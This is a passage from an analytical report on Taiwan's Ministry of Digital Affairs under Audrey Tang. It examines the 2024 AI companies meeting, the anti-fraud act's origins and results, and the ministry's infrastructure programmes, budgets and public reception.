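On 17 April Tang presented the findings to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in an online meeting. The ministry published the transcript as *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. Tang asked for clear marking of AI output and its sources, temporary suspension of users who persistently post deceptive material, and signatures or watermarks on AI-made images and video. All three measures had over 85% support in the poll.

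The companies mostly described what they were already doing. Google's Anita Chen said that in March YouTube had begun requiring creators to disclose realistic AI-made content, and that penalties would follow later in the year. Tang asked for a date, and Chen promised to come back with one. Max Chen of Meta supported labels but objected to treating AI-made content as harmful in itself. Teddy Lee of OpenAI said that the company attached data about origin to its images, but admitted that taking a screenshot removed it. Microsoft's representative had technical trouble and its technology chief was on a train, so the company added a written statement afterwards. Tang had given everyone fourteen days to edit the transcript.

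The second item was the request to test the companies' language models. The transcript is less encouraging than the ministry's account of four positive responses. Google's Chen warned that submitting models could conflict with privacy, security and trade secrets, and preferred to provide documents. Tang explained that the evaluation centre wanted only to send questions to a model shortly before its release, not to receive the model, and Chen agreed to ask colleagues again. Microsoft declined to comment because it licensed its models from OpenAI. OpenAI was open to giving researchers access, and Meta's models were already free to download.

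Tang told the companies, "I'm not speaking as a regulator here", but also said that an "upcoming anti-Fraud Act" would incorporate some of the measures. That week the ministry had become the authority in charge of large online advertising platforms.

### Which came first, the assembly or the bill?

The cabinet approved the anti-fraud bill on 9 May 2024 (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*, 2024). The proposals would require large platforms to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan, remove fraudulent advertisements, cut off suspected fraudsters and report them to the police. Platforms would also have to verify and disclose their advertisers' identities (ECCT, *Cabinet proposes stricter anti-fraud measures*, 2024). Parliament passed the act on 12 July, after Tang had left office (Chung, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third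 reading*, 2024).

In later talks Tang presented the act as the assembly's work, saying, "These were not my ministerial ideas. They were people's ideas" (SayIt). Tang said recipients of the text messages were asked what people should do together about deepfake fraud. Participants had to persuade the other nine people at their table before an idea could go forward (Tang). Tang said over 85% were happy with the resulting "bundle" and the rest could live with it, and added, "So, it became law" (SayIt).

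In the ministry's 2024 report, by contrast, the topic was information integrity, which includes fraud but is much wider, and participants separately scored options that the organisers had prepared. The report gives no vote on a bundle of measures and no figure for how many people could live with one. None of the survey items it lists concerns verifying advertisers or making platforms repay scam victims. The closest it comes is a remark that participants leaned towards an anonymous digital ID for every user. Tang did tell a group of Stanford students soon after the event that participants favoured digital signatures for advertising (Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*), so the subject may have come up in discussion.

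Tang's conversation with the American delegation, days before the assembly, is more damaging to the later story because it shows that the main ideas, and the plan to use the assembly to support them, existed before any citizen had deliberated. Tang said that Taiwan would extend identity checks from political advertisements to all advertisements that year. Platforms were already liable for investment scams, so if Facebook knowingly ran a deepfake advertisement and somebody lost a million, Facebook owed the million. Tang also said that the ministry would use the assembly's result to urge the passage of a special anti-fraud law, with the message, "This is what the people across parties already want".

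The policy also built on earlier measures. In May 2023 parliament raised the maximum sentence for fraud with deepfakes to seven years (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan amends criminal law to curb fraud using deepfakes*, 2023). The following month the cabinet issued anti-fraud guidelines coordinated by the interior and justice ministries and the telecoms and financial regulators (行政院, *新世代打擊詐欺策略行動綱領 1.5 版*, 2023). The Ministry of Justice said it had drafted the new act and three related laws to carry out those guidelines (*打詐四法三讀，展開打詐新篇章*, 2024).

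Parliament also had reasons to act apart from the assembly. Telecom and internet fraud had reached a record of over 20,000 cases in 2023, according to *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*, a study by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog. Around the time the bills reached parliament, a woman's post about her 76-year-old father, who had been tricked out of a house worth NT$30 million, spread widely online, according to a Taipei Times editorial (2024).

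Tang described the timing as "From broad listening to law in two months" (SayIt), but that fits only the amended electronic signatures act, which passed in May. Tang had told the Stanford students that this amendment was already before parliament and that all three parties had endorsed it. The anti-fraud act passed almost four months after the assembly.

The assembly could still have helped the bill pass, because no party had a majority in parliament and the results showed that voters of every party wanted tougher rules. Tang has said that it "convinced the parliament" (SayIt), without naming any legislator who changed position. The ministry made a weaker claim in 2024, writing that the results would "correspond" to the draft act, and pointed to the rule that advertisements must disclose deepfake images of people. The law and the poll do match on that rule, since almost 90% of participants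 wanted labels.

### Did the scam advertisements disappear?

According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, the act applies to platforms that fraudsters are likely to use and whose monthly visitors equal at least 5% of Taiwan's population. The ministry adapted this test from Britain's Online Safety Act. It can fine a platform up to NT$25 million for failing to remove a fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of a government notice (Shan, 2024, *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules*).

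Tang has said that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% throughout 2025 and that the problem is "all but solved" (SayIt). The number seems to come from the digital ministry's performance report for 2025 (數位發展部, *114年度施政績效報告*). The ministry scans advertising platforms for suspicious material. It found 38,139 advertisements that impersonated somebody in its worst week of 2024 and about 2,278 a week in December 2025, a fall of 94%. By the same comparison, high-risk investment advertisements fell by 98%, from 77,484 to about 1,749.

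The law probably contributed to these large falls, but the ministry compared the worst week of one year with an average month at the end of the next, which makes any decline look larger. The 94% figure covers impersonation of every kind, with or without deepfakes. It also includes only what the ministry's scanner could find, so it would improve if advertisers learned to avoid the scanner.

Meta removed over 3.1 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between January and mid-July 2026, according to *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告* (蘇, 2026). The Ministry of Digital Affairs put Meta's total since March 2024 at 10.9 million. That is about 480,000 removals a month in 2026, up from about 350,000 a month between March 2024 and the end of 2025. The increase could reflect better detection as well as more fraud, but the figures are hard to reconcile with Tang's claim that there is "essentially no" such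 advertising left (SayIt).

The ministry was still finding violations in August 2026, when it fined Meta NT$5 million over the disclosure of AI-made or deepfake images of people in advertisements and another NT$5 million over its handling of scam advertisements. Meta replied that it had dealt with over 99% of reported addresses within 24 hours (三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*).

Estimates of the money lost differ too widely to be much help. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, an American analysis, credits Taiwan's wider anti-fraud campaign with halving losses from online scams in a year, a saving of nearly US$700 million a month. Opposition legislators counted total fraud losses of NT$164.3 billion over two years, or about US$210 million a month. Both figures can be right only if they measure very different things. The campaign also included new duties for banks and telephone companies,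 so even a reliably measured fall in losses would not show how much the advertising rules contributed.

Tang had told the American delegation that deepfakes were manageable only if the largest platforms paid for the harm they caused. In September 2026 legislators from the opposition Kuomintang were still asking for this. They complained that Meta was using a subsidiary to avoid responsibility and that the ministry's fines averaged only NT$31,000 a case, according to 三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. One of them, Lai Shyh-bao, wanted to amend the act to make platforms open a branch in Taiwan and share liability for the losses.

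## What did the ministry deliver at home, and how was it judged?

Most of the ministry's work was on mobile masts, satellite links, radio frequencies, government databases, cyber security and help for businesses. In March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs gave parliament a 69-page account of its programmes, in which the AI evaluation centre and the citizens' assemblies (the Alignment Assemblies) together fill less than two pages.

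The ministry spent NT$12.6 billion of its NT$13.6 billion budget for 2023, according to its performance report (數位發展部, *112年度施政績效報告*). About 59% of the budget came from a special fund for infrastructure, which also accounted for most of the underspend. The ministry blamed slow planning of its emergency communications project and bad weather that delayed rural 5G. It also saved money on salaries because it could not fill its posts. In 2024 it spent NT$15.2 billion against a budget of NT$14.9 billion, since the special fund covered the two years together. The amount spent in 2023 is not in doubt, because the audited total is only about NT$8 million below the ministry's first figure. It is harder to check what the money achieved, because nearly all the figures on results come from the ministry.

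### Old programmes and new ones

Some of the work credited to the new ministry began before it existed. *Connection With Public Vital to Moda’s Success*, an article published by the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan in February 2023, lists TCloud, a subsidised online market for business software, as a new platform. TCloud had opened in July 2021, thirteen months before the ministry. The ministry also inherited T-Road, a secure network that agencies use to exchange data, and MyData, a website where residents can download their official records or send them to an agency or a bank. The subsidies for 5G masts began in 2021.

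The emergency satellite network, the 111 platform for official text messages and the National Institute of Cyber Security were newer. But the cabinet had already released the radio frequencies for satellite services in March 2022, before the ministry opened.

The ministry's yearly figures show how far the main programmes had come near the end of Tang's term, and what happened to them afterwards.

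| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency satellite sites | 16 | 773 | In maintenance |
| Agencies using T-Road | 40 | 50 | 66 |
| T-Road transfers a month | Over 1 million | Over 1.8 million | Over 1.8 million |
| Top-tier agencies with zero-trust identity checks | 22 | 39 | 39 |
| MyData downloads and applications, running total | 975,000 | 2.97 million | 6.8 million |

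The ministry planned to connect 70 mobile masts to the rest of the network by satellite instead of the usual cable, and to set up 700 satellite terminals in Taiwan and three abroad, all by the end of 2024. By the end of 2023 it had finished five masts and eleven terminals, or 2% of the total. It had signed the contract only that July, and it approved Chunghwa Telecom's use of OneWeb's low-orbit satellites in December. The ministry reported in its *113年度施政績效報告* that it finished all 773 sites on time. Tang's ministry planned and paid for much of the network, but most of it was probably installed after Tang left.

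The sites keep the government's chain of command connected, so they would not restore service to most households. For ordinary users, the ministry was testing "disaster roaming", in which a phone switches to a rival company's network when its own fails. The first trial, in September 2023, was very small. Staff registered the phones with the other network beforehand, and users had to select it manually.

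In February 2025 two real failures occurred, both on undersea cables to outlying islands. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Chunghwa Telecom moved Matsu's traffic to a microwave link, and the ministry asked it to reroute Penghu's traffic over other cables. These were older backups, so the failures give little evidence of how well the satellites would work. The ministry has since put more effort into the cables, approving subsidies in 2025 for four projects to strengthen landing stations. Since January 2026 the law has allowed the state to confiscate ships used to damage cables deliberately.

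Agencies had often shared data by copying whole databases onto discs. T-Road lets them request only the data they need over a protected connection. Tseng Ken-ying, a data protection lawyer, told AmCham Taiwan that T-Road should help if it brought closer monitoring, but could put data at greater risk if the central system was no more secure than the old ones.

Zero trust partly addresses that worry. A zero-trust system checks the user and the device even if the request comes from inside the government's network. The ministry aimed to have identity checks running by the end of 2024 at 47 of the agencies with the highest security rating. It reached 39 and had added no more a year later, though device checks expanded from 20 agencies to 30.

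The National Institute of Cyber Security opened in early 2023 to do research, train specialists and help agencies respond to attacks. In January 2024 it took over the centre that monitors telecoms networks around the clock. It also tests commercial zero-trust products. Thirteen had passed its identity test by the end of 2023, and only sixteen by January 2025. The ministry's own attack exercises in 2023 covered 72 agencies and found 228 weaknesses in systems open to the internet, which was more direct evidence of the need for this work.

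MyData is the clearest success among the inherited programmes, though most of its growth came under Tang's successors. Use of the site grew sevenfold in the two years after 2023, while the number of services on it rose by about a third, from 886 to 1,209.

Taiwan's Electronic Signatures Act was more than twenty years old and parliament had never amended it. The ministry published a draft amendment in June 2023, and the new version took effect on 17 May 2024, three days before Tang left. It gives electronic documents and signatures the same standing as paper. Under the old law, an electronic signature needed the other party's consent; the ministry's draft dropped that wording but let the other party refuse. If someone signs with a certificate from a licensed issuer, the law presumes that the signature is theirs. The amendment also created a way to recognise signatures from other countries.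 The ministry finished the detailed rules in November 2024. Since July 2025, officials have used the act to send takedown orders for scam material to platforms electronically, according to the ministry.

The public probably noticed the 2023 cash payments more than any of these projects. The government gave residents NT$6,000 each, and moda worked with the finance ministry and over twenty other bodies to build the payment system. People could have the money sent to a bank account or collect it from a cash machine or post office. By the end of January 2024, they had claimed 99.7% of the payments. The ministry later used this experience to build a shared system for government payouts, which it finished in 2025.

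A chatbot on the government's main website did much worse. It launched in November 2022 and had been used 4,096 times by the end of 2023, about ten times a day.

### Was moda absent from the fight against fraud?

Legislators accused the Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) of having no presence at all, in a complaint that the ministry reprinted in its April 2024 report on fraud. By their count, the cabinet's anti-fraud plan named the interior ministry 127 times, the justice ministry 99 times and moda 10 times, fewer than the foreign ministry, whose task was to repost warnings on the websites of its offices abroad. The legislators also cited an "online poll" in which 81% of people were dissatisfied with moda, the worst result for any ministry. They demanded a public report every quarter.

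The poll is almost worthless as evidence because the complaint gives no pollster, date, sample size or question, and online polls that anyone can answer tend to attract people who are already angry. The deliberative poll of March 2024 is better evidence, despite its skewed sample. Most of its participants trusted moda before the discussions began, though they could still have disliked its work on fraud.

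The legislators were right that the cabinet had given its digital ministry a small part in fighting a largely digital crime, though counting mentions is also a crude way to measure work.

Moda replied that it was responsible for three industries: online shops, third-party payment companies and game credits. It had described its job to parliament in the same way in May 2023, saying that the telecoms regulator had the lead on scam web pages. Moda could therefore fairly say that it was not in charge of the fake investment advertisements that angered many people. It took charge of large advertising platforms only in April 2024.

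In its own three industries the ministry had a reasonable record:

- **Online shops.** Criminals use leaked orders to ring customers while posing as the shop. Moda persuaded five main companies to replace the phone numbers on parcels with codes. It also looked into 57 companies over suspected leaks, and had closed 54 of the cases by March 2024, with fines or other penalties in two.
- **Payment companies.** Fraudsters can collect money through virtual accounts that these companies obtain from banks. Moda set up a register and agreed with the financial regulator that banks would refuse such accounts to companies that were not on it. By March 2024, 40 of 84 applicants had passed.
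- **Game credits.** Fraudsters tell victims to buy prepaid codes and read them out. Moda got companies to delay the credit by 48 hours and to let victims freeze a card. Reported cases fell from 1,600 in the worst month of 2023 to a little over 100 in March 2024.

The last comparison starts from the worst month, which makes the fall look larger, but a fall of more than 90% is still hard to dismiss. Fraud may not have fallen overall, since criminals could have moved to another method of payment.

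The ministry also reported 42,593 blocked scam domains from 2023 to March 2024, but that number seems to include earlier years. Tang's slides for parliament, 數位發展部's *第11屆第1會期業務報告*, listed 2,975 for 2021 and 2022 and 38,340 from 2023 to January 2024, which add up to 41,315, the running total the ministry was using at the time. The correct figure for the period in the April report is therefore probably about 39,600, so the error is small. The ministry shared credit for the blocking with the Taiwan Network Information Center, a foundation that manages Taiwan's internet addresses. The foundation ran the system with internet providers, who acted on court rulings, official orders and urgent requests from investigators.

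On 7 March 2024, Tang defended the ministry's record, according to TVBS News' *Audrey Tang highlights Ministry of Digital Affairs success* (2024). Tang said online shops under moda's supervision had stayed off the police's list of high-risk sellers for five months, but acknowledged that the public now expected more of the ministry.

### Who was responsible for the leaked household register?

In October 2022, two months after moda opened, an anonymous source told Taiwanese media that hackers had stolen and sold more than 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. AmCham Taiwan, however, put the number of people affected at more than 200,000. The interior ministry, which runs the register, denied that the data had come from its systems, and officials opened an investigation.

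Yachi Chiang, a specialist in internet law at National Taiwan Ocean University, said moda had avoided responsibility even though it presented itself as a digital regulator. Chiang's larger complaint was that, without an independent data protection office, nobody knew which agency to blame, so no one was blamed.

Chiueh Her-ming, the deputy minister, replied that the data was at least ten years old and had been stolen long before moda existed. Chiueh suspected that an agency had received the database on a disc and never destroyed it. If Chiueh was right about the date, moda could not have prevented the theft, but this doesn't answer Chiang's point. However old the data was, people whose records were for sale in 2022 needed somebody to confirm the leak and tell them what to do. Moda set the government's security standards by then, and its name made it an obvious place to turn.

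T-Road was a sensible long-term response because it would reduce the copying that Chiueh described. Chiang saw a gap between such future measures and the threats people already faced. Huang Szu-hui of the Open Culture Foundation, a Taiwanese non-profit that promotes open technology, thought moda had misread the public's anger by talking about security and the digital economy when people were thinking about their rights and personal data.

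### A ministry that few people understood

Lin Ping-you, a New Taipei city councillor, told the same magazine that "most people don't quite understand what [Moda] is doing." Huang asked whether the ministry was meant to be a consultant, a coordinator, a technical support desk or the leader of all digital policy. The article concluded that Tang's publicity had worked better abroad than at home. It drew on only a few interviews, six months after the ministry opened, so it can't show what the whole country thought. But several interviewees knew the field well, and if they were unsure of moda's role, most voters probably were too.

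Chiueh answered that moda was "organizing the government" by bringing together departments from different agencies. That accurately describes much of its work and helps explain the problem, because few people notice when two agencies start exchanging data over a better network.

It is hard to say whether the ministry was expensive to run. It had 547 staff at the end of 2023 and paid them NT$641 million that year, about 12% of its ordinary spending. At the end of 2024 it had 514 staff and had paid out NT$725 million in staff costs for the year. The budget summaries in its performance reports do not list office rent or travel separately, so they don't show how much it spent on either.

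Tang spent a week in Britain in June 2023, eight days in Israel and Belgium soon afterwards, and eight days in the United States that September. In its account to parliament, the ministry listed the meetings and speeches but not the cost. Much of this was diplomacy. The ministry said Tang's speech in Israel was the first public one there by a Taiwanese official of ministerial rank. Such diplomacy matters to a government that most countries do not formally recognise, but its value is hard to measure. More concretely, Lithuania agreed to recognise the electronic certificates that Taiwan issues to organisations, and the ministry hoped that other European countries would follow.

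### Why did foreign judges like it more?

TIME named Tang one of the hundred most influential people in AI in September 2023, and Tang received the Right Livelihood Award, an international prize based in Sweden, in 2025. Neither honour is much evidence of how well the ministry's programmes worked at home. When TIME published its list, the evaluation centre had not opened and the satellite network had barely begun. Foreign admirers could read Tang's ideas in English, hear the speeches and study the earlier Uber consultation and mask map, but they did not live with Taiwan's scam calls or concerns about household records.

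Taiwanese critics saw the fraud and the leaks every week, but they could not see failed attacks or backup links that nobody had yet needed. The ministry tried to make this work visible with very large numbers, such as 700 million attacks blocked each month in 2023. By 2025 the monthly figure was 580 million. The drop could reflect fewer attacks, weaker detection or a different way of counting, so the public can learn little from it about whether government systems are safer. The number of agencies that have met a security target is less impressive but more useful, and by that measure the ministry fell short on zero trust.

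### What lasted

Two of the ministry's six departments were originally named after Tang's ideas, "democracy network" and "plural innovation". By March 2025 the ministry was calling them the departments of international affairs and data innovation. Its stated aims changed in the same direction, from linking up the world's democracies in its report for 2024 to strengthening "digital alliances" in its report for 2025.

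Some of the work continued under the new names. Tang's ministry had planned a public library of government software, which held 44 programs by February 2025. The ministry had also started researching digital credentials that people could keep on their phones. This became a "digital wallet", which began a trial in December 2025. The trial covered visitor sign-in and parcel collection at convenience stores, and the wallet had 91,000 downloads. The Alignment Assemblies are less prominent. The ministry listed its partnership with the Collective Intelligence Project among the international and civic achievements of 2023, but it left the March 2024 assembly out of the same chapter for 2024.

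Under Huang Yen-nun, the ministry called fighting fraud, the digital economy and resilience its "three arrows". The report for 2025, published under Lin Yi-jing, lists the AI industry, cyber security, fighting fraud and digital government as its four priorities. The ministry now lends computing power to Taiwanese software companies and plans to expand its pool from 40 AI chips to 140. Neither minister made public participation a headline priority.

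Both ministers also faced a parliament in which the opposition could cut their budget. On 20 January 2025 Lin, then a deputy minister, warned that the proposed cuts would weaken cyber defence, emergency communications and support for AI companies, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Lin complained that the public took much of the ministry's work for granted, such as the network that government services run on.

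The ministry's budget fell from NT$14.9 billion in 2024 to NT$10.5 billion in 2025. About 70% of the fall was in the special infrastructure fund, which had moved into a new phase, so the January cuts don't explain all of it. The ordinary budget fell by 18%, to NT$5.8 billion. The ministry kept the key satellite sites running but stopped two of its 44 monitored projects at the start of the year, and restarted them only after parliament passed a supplementary budget in August.
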